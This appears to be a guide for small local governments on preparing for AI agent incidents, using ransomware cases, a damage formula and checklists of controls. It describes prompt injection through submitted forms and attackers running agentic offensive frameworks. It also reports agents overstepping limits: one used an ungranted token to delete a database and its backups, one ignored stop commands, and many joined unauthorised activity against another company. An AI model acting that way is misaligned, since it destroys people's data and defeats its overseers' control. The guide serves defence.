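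Even a low average success rate for attacks might not be reassuring, because an attacker can keep trying. If each malicious form had a 1% chance of working and an attacker submitted 300, the chance of at least one success would be about 95%. With a 0.1% chance per form, it would still be about one in four. These figures assume that each attempt is independent. A filter that blocks a trick once may block it every time, but an attacker can also learn from failures and change the wording. The city might also notice 300 strange permit applications, particularly from the same person.

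There is less evidence of criminal use. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools to hijack agents through the material they read. No well-documented case of criminals doing this to a public body seems to have surfaced. One likely reason is that they rarely need to. The attacks that the NCSC saw in autumn 2026 exploited familiar weaknesses, and a criminal who can log in with a stolen password has little reason to hide instructions in a permit form. Some hijacks may also have gone unnoticed, because a criminal using a city's agent has good reason to conceal it.

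### Attackers who run their own agents

Attackers also break into networks with their own AI agents rather than hijacking the city's, so a town that uses no AI can still be a target. They use software known as agentic offensive frameworks, in which AI agents carry out stages of an attack, such as finding exposed systems, testing passwords and exploring a network. Some of these frameworks, like the widely used ARTEX, began as tools for testing an organisation's own defences.

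CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert dated 30 November, reports "numerous" incidents involving these frameworks, including some at state and local governments. CISA would not tell reporters how many federal agencies were affected, according to *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026). Companies that respond to attacks told Reuters they had seen between 30% and 100% more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier. AI may not explain all of that increase.

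CISA reports that the tools let attackers work faster and at greater scale, but it gives no figure for either. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) that attackers have begun using agents to carry out several stages of an attack with minimal human input. The highlights of that assessment contain no speed figure either.

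The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026) describes a group called Storm-0940 that used ARTEX against hundreds of organisations. In some cases, the group went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to its cloud systems in less than three hours. The agency's later advisory, *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026), adds that reconnaissance and break-ins that once took days or weeks can now take minutes, although people still choose the targets and oversee the operation.

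The three-hour figure covers only the fast cases and excludes any time spent on theft or encryption, so it is not directly comparable with the 26 days that Royal spent in Dallas's network. But Dallas took about eight hours to start disconnecting servers after its staff identified a possible attack. In that time, a group working at Storm-0940's best pace could have gained privileged access to a second organisation and then a third.

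Scale may matter more than speed for small towns. In *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, Zorz (2026) reports an argument by Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, that skilled attackers used to be scarce and therefore concentrated on valuable targets. Agents are cheap enough to run that attackers can examine everybody's old software and forgotten web pages, so being obscure no longer offers much protection. In a GAO example that fits his argument, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services in February 2026 to run a widespread attack with stolen credentials, on devices that had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication.

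CISA's advice is mostly familiar because attackers are using familiar methods. It tells organisations to reduce what they expose to the internet, install security updates promptly, use phishing-resistant login checks, give accounts only the access they need and divide networks into separate parts. It also recommends keeping logs on a separate, protected system and watching for sudden bursts of activity and disabled security tools. Its advice on response is more pointed, and asks organisations to name people who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions". The Canadian agency wants organisations to practise for incidents that unfold in hours rather than days. In *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos says that the person who gets the alert at a small water utility at 2 a.m. may also have to work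 out what to disconnect without cutting off the water.

The GAO offers 16 options for policymakers. One is to require human authorisation before a defensive AI tool takes any consequential action. This would guard against a security tool mistakenly shutting down a dispatch system, but it could also lose the time the tool was supposed to save. Roth notes that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a system offline can still take an hour. Approving certain actions in advance, as CISA suggests, would keep a person responsible for the decision without the delay.

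The NCSC finds the attackers' tools noisy and therefore easy to detect for now, but warns that this may change if later versions put stealth first (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). An alarm set to catch thousands of rapid login attempts would probably catch ARTEX, but it would miss a permits agent that sent one extra email.

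## Which weaknesses would decide an AI agent incident

Judging by ten cases from 2020 to 2026, detection and backups changed the outcome more often than authority or communication did. In the table, "worse" marks a weakness that added to the harm, "better" marks a strength that reduced it, and "unclear" means the published evidence is inconclusive.

| Case | Detection | Authority | Backups | Communication |
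|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackney, 2020 | Better: staff interrupted the deletion of backups | Unclear | Worse: the council lost some data for good | Unclear |
| Suffolk County, 2022 | Worse: warnings led to no proper search | Probably worse: nobody could order a countywide shutdown | Better: the clerk's office saved its copies | Unclear |
| Dallas, 2023 | Worse: 26 days of theft before anyone noticed | Unclear: no published reason for the eight-hour delay | Better: staff restored servers from backups | No clear effect |
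| Hamilton, 2024 | Unclear | Unclear | Better: some backups survived | Unclear |
| Columbus, 2024 | Mixed: soon enough to prevent encryption, too late to prevent theft | Better: shutdown the same night | Unclear | Worse: the mayor wrongly reassured victims |
| St. Paul, 2025 | Better: first alert three days before the attempted encryption | Unclear | Unclear | Slightly worse: only employees got early protection |
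| Nevada, 2025 | Worse: staff missed the backdoor in June | Unclear: no published shutdown times | Worse: the attacker deleted the backup volumes | Unclear |
| OpenClaw inbox, 2026 | No effect: the owner noticed at once | Worse: the agent ignored her stop commands | Unclear | No effect |
| PocketOS, 2026 | No effect: over in nine seconds | No effect | Worse: the backups went with the data | Worse: finding the right person took longer than the repair |
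| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026 | Worse: OpenAI missed signs from May onwards | Unclear | No effect | Worse: staff did not pass on what they had seen |

The labels are judgements, and some could reasonably be reversed. For example, the thieves in Suffolk County had probably taken most of the data before the slow shutdown began, so the delay may not have mattered much.

Authority is the least well documented of the four. It is unclear in six cases because organisations publish the time of a shutdown but seldom explain who could have ordered it sooner. This gap in the evidence doesn't mean that authority is unimportant.

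The three agent cases have little in common. PocketOS suffered mainly from bad backups, the owner of the OpenClaw inbox had no way to force her agent to stop, and OpenAI overlooked early signs. Most of the difference comes from how fast the agents acted, how long they kept going and how much of the harm people could reverse.

### A formula for lasting damage

A simple formula combines these things:

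Lasting damage = harmful actions per hour × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop) × share that cannot be undone

This example is only illustrative because nobody has published such figures for a real city agent. Weak detection makes people slow to notice a problem, and weak authority makes them slow to decide and to stop the agent. Good backups and a good action log lower the share of errors that staff cannot undo. Communication is not in the formula, but it affects how much each remaining error harms the person involved.

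A town's benefits agent might misread a rule change and start making 300 wrong changes an hour to households' records. If the town responded as fast as Dallas did, it would stop the agent after 8 hours and 56 minutes and about 2,680 wrong changes. Roughly 250 of those would happen in the 50 minutes before the first alert, and the other 2,430 after somebody had reason to suspect a problem. Stopping the agent within an hour of the first error would limit the total to at most about 300.

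| Response | Wrong changes | Lasting errors if staff can undo none | Lasting errors if staff can undo 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours 56 minutes | 2,680 | 2,680 | 134 |
| 1 hour | 300 | 300 | 15 |

In this example, being able to reverse errors matters more than speed. The slow town, which reverses 95% of its errors, has 134 lasting errors, fewer than half as many as the quick town, which can reverse none. The slow town would need to reverse about 89% of its errors to match the quick town.

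Reversible errors still take work to correct. If each record takes ten minutes, one caseworker would need between eleven and twelve weeks to correct the slow town's errors and little more than a week to correct the quick town's.

The formula is crudest where it treats time and reversibility as separate. If the town sends its payment file to the bank at 8 a.m., the 1,780 wrong changes the agent has made by then all become wrong payments at once. If the town had stopped the agent at 3:04 a.m., it would have had nearly five hours to correct the records before any money moved. After a deadline like this, errors that were easy to fix become expensive, so stopping the agent an hour sooner matters far more before the payment run than after it.

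A slow agent can also do more damage than a fast one if it goes unnoticed for longer. An agent making three wrong changes an hour would make 1,872 in 26 days, which is how long the intruders in Dallas went unnoticed. That is six times as many as the fast agent made in its one hour.

### Deletion in nine seconds

Now suppose the agent deletes the whole benefits database of 40,000 records in nine seconds, the time PocketOS's agent took. Staff would lose all the records whether they noticed after ten minutes or nine hours.

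The outcome depends on what the agent's account can do and whether the town keeps a separate backup. If the account cannot delete the database, the town loses no data. If it can, but the town makes a separate backup every night, staff lose at most a day's entries, perhaps 500. Without either protection, the town can recover its data only if its hosting company kept a copy and is willing to look for it.

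A town cannot always count on a vendor to recover deleted data. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a database volume and asked for any earlier copy. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that this type of command caused an "immediate, permanent deletion without a grace period", and that the 48-hour recovery window covered only deletions made through the website. PocketOS's agent used the same type of command, yet Railway recovered the data. Technical differences may explain this, but so may a post PocketOS's founder had written, which millions of people saw. A small town should not plan on getting that much attention.

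A short ransomware attack can also leave permanent gaps in a city's data. The 2019 attack on Albany, New York, ended within five hours and left critical systems intact, but the city lost some data, such as building permits, and needed months to restore it, according to Newsday.

### Payments, letters and disclosed data

Some of an agent's actions have effects outside the local government. It might pay the wrong account, write to a family that its housing support has ended, or email somebody's medical history to a stranger. A backup can restore the town's own records, but it can't undo these actions, and stopping the agent only limits how many more occur.

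Some of these actions can be reversed for a while. Staff can pull a letter from the print room before the afternoon collection, and a bank can sometimes recall a payment if asked quickly. An email usually cannot be recalled after a few seconds. Even a prompt correction may come too late for a tenant who has already borrowed money because of the first letter, and recovering an overpayment harms a household that has already spent the money.

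Ransomware reports are good evidence here because criminals usually steal data before they encrypt anything. Dallas rebuilt its servers but never regained control of the data that the Royal group had copied. Columbus prevented the encryption but still had to notify 500,000 people that attackers had stolen their data. It did so in early October 2024 (SiliconANGLE, 2024), about two months after the criminals published the files.

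People who sell recovery products tend to say less about actions that can't be undone. In StateTech's *AI Innovation in State and Local Governments Requires Reversibility* (2026), Lou Karu of Rubrik, which sells data backup and recovery, argues that agencies can expand their use of agents with confidence when every action "can be tracked, audited and undone". This is a good standard for changes to a database. Applied literally, though, it would rule out any agent that sends messages or money, because no product can undo the disclosure of a medical history to a stranger.

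A delay before such actions take effect helps more than a backup. Abdelwahab describes Railway's approach to deletions as "make the destructive thing slow", and a town could likewise hold payments overnight. This helps only if somebody checks the payments before they go out.

### Detection without a ransom note

Ransomware is an imperfect guide to AI agent incidents because the criminals eventually announce themselves, while an agent that miscalculates benefits may give no sign of the error. Detection is therefore more important for agents than for ransomware.

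Some agents' mistakes are obvious. The owners of PocketOS and of the OpenClaw inbox both knew within minutes, because the data they were using vanished. A town would also hear from its residents. Someone whose payment stops will probably ring that week, but someone who gets £40 a month too much probably won't, so complaints are a reasonable way to detect errors that hurt people and a poor way to detect errors that cost the town money.

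Complaints are even less useful when no single decision looks wrong. Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, asks how an organisation would respond if a biased algorithm systematically affected a protected group of job applicants or employees (Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*). A benefits agent could do the same by asking one group of applicants for more evidence than another. Each request would look reasonable, and only a comparison across hundreds of cases would reveal the pattern. Ransomware reports don't help here, because they describe nothing like a fault that has no starting time and no obviously damaged file.

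Buying more alarms is unlikely to solve the problem, because Suffolk County's staff could not keep up with the alerts they already had. They also tolerated at least one oddity for a long time. According to Messenger Papers, IT personnel knew about Bitcoin mining in the county clerk's office before August 2021, more than a year before the attack. The legislative committee could not tell whether the mining had contributed to the attack. But people get used to strange behaviour that causes no visible trouble, and they could easily get used to an AI agent that occasionally does something odd but harmless.

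### Stopping one account instead of a network

Authority to shut systems down should matter less for most agents than it did for ransomware, because stopping an agent usually causes little disruption. A technician in Dallas who disconnected servers at 2:54 a.m. would have risked interrupting police dispatch. St. Paul shut down its whole network on 28 July 2025 and had restored only 75% of its systems by 22 October, according to Route Fifty. Disabling a benefits agent's account, by contrast, sends the work back to caseworkers for a day or two. When a mistaken stop does so little harm, a town can let junior staff make the decision.

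However, withdrawing a credential does not stop an intruder who has another way in. St. Paul deactivated the compromised accounts at once, but the attackers kept going and forced the wider shutdown three days later (City of Saint Paul).

The same is true of an agent. PocketOS's agent used a token that nobody had given it, so disabling the login for its assigned task would not have prevented the deletion. OpenAI's case was harder because the agents helped one another. Alan Shark writes in StateTech's *When AI Agents Go Too Far* (2026) that more than 1,000 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 became involved in the unauthorised activity against Hugging Face. A town with one permits agent will not face anything like that, but a small version of it might occur in a town where every department has agents that read the same shared folders.

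Even when staff suspect a hijacking, disabling the agent before looking for an intruder means they don't have to choose between doing nothing and taking down essential services. That choice seems to have paralysed Dallas.

Stopping an agent will also become more disruptive as people come to depend on it. The voice agent at the San Diego County sheriff's communications centre answers an average of up to 1,100 non-emergency calls a day. If it began misrouting them, switching it off would send all those calls back to human staff, and the centre might have fewer staff by then because of the agent. In a few years, cities could hesitate to switch off agents as they hesitated to disconnect servers. A town that leaves it unclear who can stop an agent, because switching one off is easy today, may regret it.

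Some evidence suggests that having somebody in charge helps. According to Smart Cities Dive, St. Paul's mayor, Melvin Carter, said that earlier measures, including creating the post of chief information security officer in 2022, had made the city ready to mobilise and prevented a worse breach. A mayor has an interest in praising his own administration's decisions, and St. Paul still took three days to shut everything down. But Suffolk County had no chief information security officer, and its warnings went from person to person without anyone taking responsibility for them.

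### Backups that contain the mistake

The backup from the night before a ransomware attack usually holds good data, unless the attacker has deleted it. But when an AI agent makes errors that go unnoticed, each night's backup includes that day's errors. A town that keeps 14 nightly backups and discovers the errors after 26 days has no backup from before they began.

Keeping copies for longer solves only part of this. Suppose the town has a clean copy from 26 days earlier and its staff make 500 correct changes a day. Restoring that copy would remove the slow agent's 1,872 wrong changes but also 13,000 correct ones, doing far more damage than the agent did. Staff could still use the old copy to look up what a household's record said before the agent changed it, but they would need the action log to know which households to look up.

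Backups are therefore less useful against quiet errors than against ransomware, and much of the recovery that people expect from backups depends on the action log instead. But backups matter at least as much against deletion by an agent as against ransomware, because a town has no chance of interrupting a deletion that takes nine seconds. In the ransomware attack on Hackney, staff saved most of their backup while the attackers were still deleting it.

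An existing backup system may be poorly suited to either job. The "generic approaches" that the City of Dallas used for some applications can restore a server that criminals have encrypted, but they would not show a caseworker that the agent had lowered a resident's payment, or when and why it did so.

### Telling people which records are wrong

Ransomware gives officials a reason to stay quiet for a while. St. Paul waited four days to tell the public because it did not want the attackers to know they had been discovered, Mayor Carter explained in Star Tribune's *St. Paul employee data could be at risk in cyberattack*. He went public after learning that employees' data was at risk. This reason for silence doesn't apply when an agent misbehaves on its own. It does apply when an agent is hijacked, since an attacker who learns of the discovery may hurry to use whatever access remains, but disabling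 the agent's account makes this much less of a concern.

An agent incident should also leave telephones and email working, which makes communication easier. After Suffolk County's ransomware attack, staff had to use personal phones, personal email and cloud services, according to Messenger Papers. The difficulty after an agent incident is working out whom to contact. In the imagined town, 2,680 households have wrong records and thousands of others do not. A good log would let the town write only to the 2,680 affected. Without one, it has to warn every claimant that a recent letter may be false, and some will then ignore letters that are true.

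Communication is also the only one of the four that can reduce harm after a letter has reached a resident. A phone call on the same day can stop a tenant from giving up a flat. Communication therefore matters more in an agent incident than in many ransomware attacks, where the most useful thing officials can tell most residents is which offices are open.

Officials will be tempted to reassure people by describing what the agent was supposed to be able to reach. Carter made a similar mistake in St. Paul when he said, "The city doesn't have Social Security numbers on random residents", and explained that it held such details only for people with some financial relationship with the city. The stolen files included Social Security numbers and covered more people than employees, though the city did not specify whose numbers they were. A town that announced that its permits agent had no access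 to social care records would be making the same sort of assumption unless someone had checked what the agent's account could open.

First accounts of an incident also tend to last. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary dated three days after the deletion, describes a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss". Railway recovered the data around the date of the summary, but anyone who reads only the OECD entry will think that PocketOS lost it.

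### When the vendor holds the logs and the switch

Ransomware victims normally own the evidence of the attack. Investigators could date the break-in at Dallas to 7 April because the city had its own system logs. When a vendor hosts an AI agent, the vendor may hold the records, and some of them do not last long. Hengesbaugh lists the prompts, the outputs, the agent's memory and the history of the tools it used among the evidence an organisation could lose after an AI incident. Without these records, the town may never find the first wrong change, and in that case it cannot tell which backups are clean or which households to contact.

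The vendor may also be the only one able to switch the agent off. In the formula, each hour spent waiting for the vendor's support desk adds 300 wrong changes, so a four-hour wait adds 1,200. A town can avoid the wait if the agent signs in to the town's case system with an account that the town manages, because staff can disable that account. They cannot do this if the same company hosts both the agent and the case system and controls the logins to both.

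Probably the most serious objection to using ransomware reports as a guide is that most of them describe an organisation that could at least shut down its own systems. Still, they offer some evidence about depending on others for records. When the encryption began in Suffolk County, the clerk's office had received only an offer of some of the traffic records it had requested from the county's IT department. Both offices belonged to the same government, which ought to have made sharing easier. A small town asking a large software company for its logs may well do worse.

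A vendor also brings advantages. It may have engineers working at 3 a.m., which few towns do, and it might notice the problem first because it sees the same error in several towns. But OpenAI's delays in 2026 are a reason to worry about how quickly a vendor would tell them.

### Do permissions outrank all four?

All four weaknesses concern what happens after something has gone wrong. An agent's permissions limit how much can go wrong, and there is a strong case for putting them first.

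PocketOS is the best evidence that excessive permissions could decide an incident. The token that its agent found was long-lived and "account-scoped", according to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). If the token had covered only web domains, as its owner intended, there would have been no deletion to notice, and nobody would have needed to authorise a stop, find a backup or telephone anyone. Shark draws the same lesson for governments from the OpenAI escape, arguing that agents with excessive permissions can pursue badly defined goals in ways their operators never intended.

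The case is much weaker for the benefits agent. Its job is to change benefits records, so all 2,680 of its errors fall within its authorised access. The town could instead cap the number of changes per hour. If the agent normally makes about 40 an hour, a limit of 50 would cut the total over 8 hours and 56 minutes from 2,680 to about 447, and a sudden halt at the limit would be a useful alarm. Only detection can catch the slow agent making three wrong changes an hour, because it would stay under the cap.

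The other measures depend on a list of the agents in use, because staff can't disable the account of an agent they don't know about. Local governments have trouble keeping such lists even for ordinary equipment. Security consultants working for Suffolk County in 2022 found "unsanctioned internet connections" and 42 items from a prohibited foreign supplier on its network, according to Newsday. Dallas was still setting up a database to track its hardware and software when it published its after-action report. A list of agents will probably be harder to keep up to date than a list of servers, because an employee can connect an agent to a work mailbox in a few minutes, without a purchase order or new equipment.

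The next table ranks the four weaknesses from 1 (most important) to 4 for each type of incident, and compares narrower permissions with them. The ransomware row is for reference.

| Type of incident | Detection | Authority | Backups | Communication | Would narrower permissions matter more than all four? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | Sometimes |
| Many obvious wrong changes in a few hours | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Only through a cap on changes |
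| Quiet wrong changes over weeks | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | No |
| Deletion in seconds | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Payments, letters and disclosures | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | Yes, if the agent can do its job without sending them |
| Break-in by another organisation's agent | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | Partly, by limiting what a stolen login can open |

Authority ranks first for obvious errors because a town that responded on Dallas's timetable would make about nine-tenths of its errors after the first alert. It ranks last for quiet errors because stopping the agent is easy once somebody knows about them. Communication ranks second for deletion because in the PocketOS incident the repair took half an hour, but finding the person who could do it took far longer. A town with a good separate backup of its own wouldn't need to find that person.

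The rankings are uncertain, partly because only a few agent incidents have good public accounts and none of those involves a local government's own agent. They can also make the weaknesses look more independent than they are. Richard Donoghue, the lawyer for Suffolk County's legislative committee, said that the attack there "was not a single point of failure scenario", and blamed a combination of outdated systems, poor planning and missed warnings. Weaknesses also combine in the formula, because its terms multiply. A town that halves both its response time and the share of errors it cannot undo ends up with a quarter of the damage, so modest improvements in two places can reduce the damage more than a large improvement in one.

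Nobody knows how common each type of incident will be, but a town can narrow the possibilities by looking at what its agents' accounts can do. An agent that sorts repair requests, like the one in Kyle, Texas, is most likely to make wrong changes, which staff can correct using a log. An agent that routes telephone calls keeps few records worth restoring. If its mistakes send callers to the wrong desk or lead them to give up, the town would have to find those callers and call them back.

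## What a local government can put in place beforehand

A town can start by listing its agents and recording what each one's account can do. In *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners tell organisations to keep such a register, compare it regularly with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any agent missing from it. US states have begun something similar. *Beyond Generation* (2026), from NASCIO, the association of state technology chiefs, reports that 84% of states document how they use AI. But a list of uses doesn't help much during an incident unless it also shows what each agent can reach.

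| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Job | Checks applications for missing documents |
| Owner | The permits manager, by name |
| Account | One account, used by nothing else and managed by the town |
| Can read | Permit applications, zoning map |
| Can add or change | Application status and notes |
| Can delete | Nothing |
| Can send outside the town | Emails to applicants, at most 20 an hour |
| Pace | About 40 changes in a busy hour, blocked at 50 |
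| Other logins within reach | None found on 3 November |
| How to stop it | Page 1 of the duty folder |
| Last stop test | 3 November, took four minutes |
| Log | Copied every night to storage the agent cannot reach |

People are most likely to skip the line about other logins, which is where PocketOS went wrong. To fill it in, IT staff search every folder the agent can read for passwords and tokens, and move any they find to a place the agent can't read.

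Finding the agents means checking several sources. Microsoft's and Google's administration pages show which outside applications employees have connected to their work accounts. Departments know about tools they bought themselves, and suppliers can say whether an update has added an agent to software the town already uses. A larger government could use the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile in the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), but the explanation of the profile is about 16 pages long, and a small town can fit what it needs on one page.

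### A person on every shift who can stop an agent

The authority to stop an AI agent should be in writing and signed by the town manager. Two sentences are enough: "The duty supervisor may disable any agent's account at any time without asking anyone. Nobody will be disciplined for stopping an agent by mistake."

A town with two IT staff has nobody from IT on duty at night, but it may have a police dispatch supervisor or a water plant operator. IT can give that person the right to disable the agents' accounts and nothing else, so anyone who stole the login could only switch agents off. If nobody suitable works at night, the town can block the agents from signing in outside office hours. This costs nothing and suits an agent that checks forms, but not one that answers the phone.

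The town then has to test the procedure. Somebody gives the agent a dummy case, the duty supervisor disables the account, and a third person times how long it takes until the agent's next change fails. Software that has already signed in can sometimes keep working until its session expires, perhaps an hour later, and an agent making 300 wrong changes an hour would make another 300 in that time. *Careful Adoption* gives an invented example of this fault, in which an attacker reaches customers' accounts because a customer-support agent relies on old permission checks. The duty folder should therefore explain how to end the agent's open sessions as well as how to disable its account.

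### Logs and a weekly check

An action log needs to include the time of each change, the agent's account, the record changed, the old and new values, and the document or message the agent was working from. Staff need the old value to reverse the change, and that document or message to tell whether somebody hijacked the agent. *Careful Adoption* adds that agents should have no write access to logs and that a person should approve any request to delete one.

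The log takes up little storage. An agent that makes 40 changes an hour for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, makes 80,000 changes. At ten kilobytes each, they take up less than one gigabyte. Copies of everything the agent read would take more space and contain residents' personal details, so the town has to restrict who can open them. Thirteen months is a sensible minimum to keep a log, because some errors are only found at a yearly review.

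Somebody also has to check the agent's work for errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. The easiest way is probably for a caseworker to compare 30 of the agent's changes, chosen at random, with the original documents each week. If three in every 40 changes are wrong, a sample of 30 has about a 90% chance of including at least one error. If only one in 100 is wrong, the chance is about 26% in the first week, rising to 70% over four weeks. At five minutes per change, the check takes two and a half hours a week.

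The arithmetic holds only if the caseworker recognises an error when it appears. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of automated systems wears down the judgement people need to supervise them. It is a position paper that draws on earlier research, so it doesn't show how fast this would happen in a benefits office. A town can test its reviewers by occasionally adding a known error to the sample.

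### Backups the town controls

Nevada's experience shows why the backup needs its own accounts and a time lock. Agents add two requirements. Because their errors can go unnoticed for weeks, the town should keep one copy from each month for a year, so that staff can look up earlier versions of a record. If a vendor hosts the records, the town should also ask for a nightly export to its own storage. The car rental businesses that used PocketOS had no such copy. Every three months, someone should restore one database and check that it opens.

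### Limits that the system enforces

An agent's instructions can include any number of rules, but a limit is only dependable if another system applies it. GMU CARE (2026), a group at George Mason University, argues that most agents can act without any component able to block, repair or certify an action first. The group also wants organisations to decide in advance what will trigger a human review. For most towns, four limits would do most of the work:

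1. The agent's account cannot delete records. If the software doesn't allow that setting, deletions wait for at least seven days, which covers a long weekend.
2. The system blocks the account when it exceeds its busiest normal hour by a quarter, and alerts the duty supervisor.
3. Payments wait overnight, and a person compares the total with the last run before releasing them.
4. The bank refuses any payment file above a daily maximum, and any payment to a new account that a second person has not approved.

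The bank's limit is useful because nothing inside the town's network can change it, provided the agent has no access to the bank login. Suppose a normal run is $2 million and the maximum is $2.05 million. If an agent added $40 to each of 1,780 households' payments, the total would be about $71,000 too high and the bank would reject the file. The limit wouldn't catch a $40 cut to the same payments, so a person should also check for unexpected decreases.

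*Careful Adoption* says that the people running the agent should decide which actions need approval, and never leave that decision to the agent. Too many approvals are also a problem, since someone who has to approve 200 ordinary changes a day will soon stop reading them.

### Contract terms

A town that buys an agent depends on its vendor for evidence. The contract should include these terms, in a lawyer's wording:

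- The vendor telephones a named official within 24 hours of suspecting that the agent, or another customer's copy of it, has been hijacked or has acted outside its limits.
- The vendor keeps a record of what the agent read and did for 13 months, and supplies a copy within 24 hours of a request.
- The town can stop the agent at any time without a penalty, and the vendor answers an emergency number day and night.
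- The vendor gives the agent no new tools or access without the town's written consent.

A 24-hour deadline leaves time to meet a 72-hour legal deadline. The telephone call matters because an email sent to a general inbox on a Friday evening may go unread until Monday.

A large software company may refuse to rewrite its standard contract for a town of 8,000 people. The GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies, tries to solve this by negotiating as a group. It had more than 850 member agencies by September 2025 and offers templates for policies and vendor contracts, according to the National Academies' *Improving How State and Local Governments Use AI* (2025). Even a refusal helps a town judge a vendor, because one that won't share logs is a poor choice for anything involving benefits or child protection.

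### Running the service by hand

Each service that uses an agent needs a printed page of instructions for working without it, kept with paper copies of the forms and telephone numbers. Staff should spend half a day twice a year working from that page. Dallas's dispatchers could switch to paper during the 2023 ransomware attack because they had practised.

Drills also reveal dependencies that nobody has thought about. The CIS's *How the MS-ISAC Provided Support After a Ransomware Incident* describes an unnamed Midwestern city, apparently St. Paul, where a web-based system controlled the police evidence lockers. When the network went down, officers couldn't open them. The police impound lot could take only cash. A drill would probably have revealed both problems.

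The agent may also change who is available to do the work. If a town cuts its permits staff from four to two because an agent handles routine cases, the manual procedure has to work with two people. The page should list the cases that can wait, and the manager should agree to the list before cutting the posts.

### Notices for residents who got a wrong decision

A town can write most of its letter of correction in advance. A draft for housing support might read:

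> On [date] we wrote to tell you that your housing support would end. That letter was a mistake. Your support has not changed, and your next payment will arrive on [date]. If you have borrowed money, or given notice on your home, because of our letter, please call [name] on [number] today and we will help you put it right. We will not ask for your bank details.

The last sentence is there because criminals exploit confusion. After the attack on the Midwestern city, someone sent residents fake invoices in the city's name.

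The town needs a second draft letter for the days when it doesn't yet know which decisions are wrong. The letter has to state what will happen to payments in the meantime, which is a policy decision. Paying everybody at the old rate protects tenants but will overpay some people, and the town would have to decide whether to ask for the money back. Councillors can discuss this in advance, so that a benefits manager doesn't have to settle it in an hour. Nevada's four questions about disclosure can still guide a press statement, but the people affected should get their letters first, in the languages they read.

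### What it costs, and what to do first

These estimates are for a town with two IT staff and three AI agents, one of which changes records about people. No published survey gives real figures, so the estimates are a starting point.

| Measure | Setting it up | Each year afterwards | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of agents | 1 day | 12 hours | IT |
| Narrower access and hourly caps | 3 days | Part of the register | IT, with vendors |
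| Stop authority and tests | Half a day | 4 hours | IT and duty staff |
| Separate backup and test restores | 4 days, plus perhaps $100 to $300 a month | 16 hours | IT |
| Action log | 3 days, if the product can export one | Part of the weekly check | IT |
| Weekly check of 30 changes | Half a day | 130 hours | The department using the agent |
| Payment hold and bank limits | 1 day | 10 hours | Finance |
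| Contract terms | 1 day per contract | At renewal | Lawyer |
| Manual procedures and drills | 1 day per service | 24 hours | Each department |
| Draft notices | Half a day | Little | Benefits and communications |
| Tabletop exercise | None | 24 hours | Eight people |

A town with two IT staff should start with the first three rows, which one person could finish in four and a half days. They cost almost nothing and greatly reduce the chance of a deletion like the one at PocketOS. The separate backup should follow in the second week, or come first if the town has no backup safe from deletion by an intruder, since ransomware is the more likely emergency today. Logs come third. The contract terms can wait for renewal unless the vendor hosts both the agent and the records, in which case the town has no other way to get the evidence.

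The yearly work takes 220 hours, or a little over four hours a week, and more than half of it is the weekly check. An agent that changes records about people is therefore not worth having if it saves a department only three hours a week. An agent that only answers questions from public documents needs much less work.

### What the existing guidance asks for

*Careful Adoption*, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, is the most detailed guide for organisations that adopt agents and covers most of the technical measures above. Besides registers and limits, it recommends giving agents little access at first and adding more in stages, testing incident procedures regularly, and having agents stop and check with a person when they are unsure. But it contains more than 100 recommended practices, including cryptographic checks that a two-person team could not build, and does not say which to do first.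 It also doesn't mention backups, manual procedures or telling the people affected. Its readers are mainly security staff, and those three measures belong partly to other departments.

The Urban Institute's August 2026 playbook has four principles: a clear purpose, oversight and ownership, reducing known risks, and an accessible audit trail. It is written for people who build agents for non-experts, such as a state agency making a tool to help residents apply for benefits. It was not written for organisations that buy a general AI tool for all their staff, which is how many small towns will start. It still gives small teams good advice, which is to deal with the risks that matter most for their particular agent, write down what they have left undone and why, and plan to close the gaps later.

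*AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), from In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, says every AI system needs a short-term containment plan before anyone deploys it, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks. A permits agent's plan could be one line: "We switch it off and process applications by hand." Brennen also lists nine topics for an incident policy, including who makes decisions, how to sort incidents by seriousness, how to preserve evidence, how to communicate, and when to watch a faulty system and when to stop it. The list does not include restoring data or running the service by hand. A town should nearly always stop a faulty agent, since a good log will show what it did, though an intelligence agency may have reason to keep watching an intruder.

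The GovAI Coalition has an incident plan template written for public agencies, and the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, has an incident response framework. A town could base its own plan on either one. The ten federal practices of October 2026 are less useful to towns because they are mainly for organisations that train or test agents.

### A two-hour exercise

This tabletop exercise needs the town manager, the benefits manager, a caseworker, the finance officer, someone from IT, the lawyer, whoever handles the press and a supervisor who works nights. An official from a neighbouring town can run it, since an outsider can ask the manager awkward questions more easily than a colleague can. The group may use only the plans, telephone numbers and access that exist on the day. Whenever someone says "I assume", the person running the exercise writes down the assumption.

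| Minutes | Prompt | The group's task |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | The benefits agent has worked well for eight months. | Find its entry in the register. |
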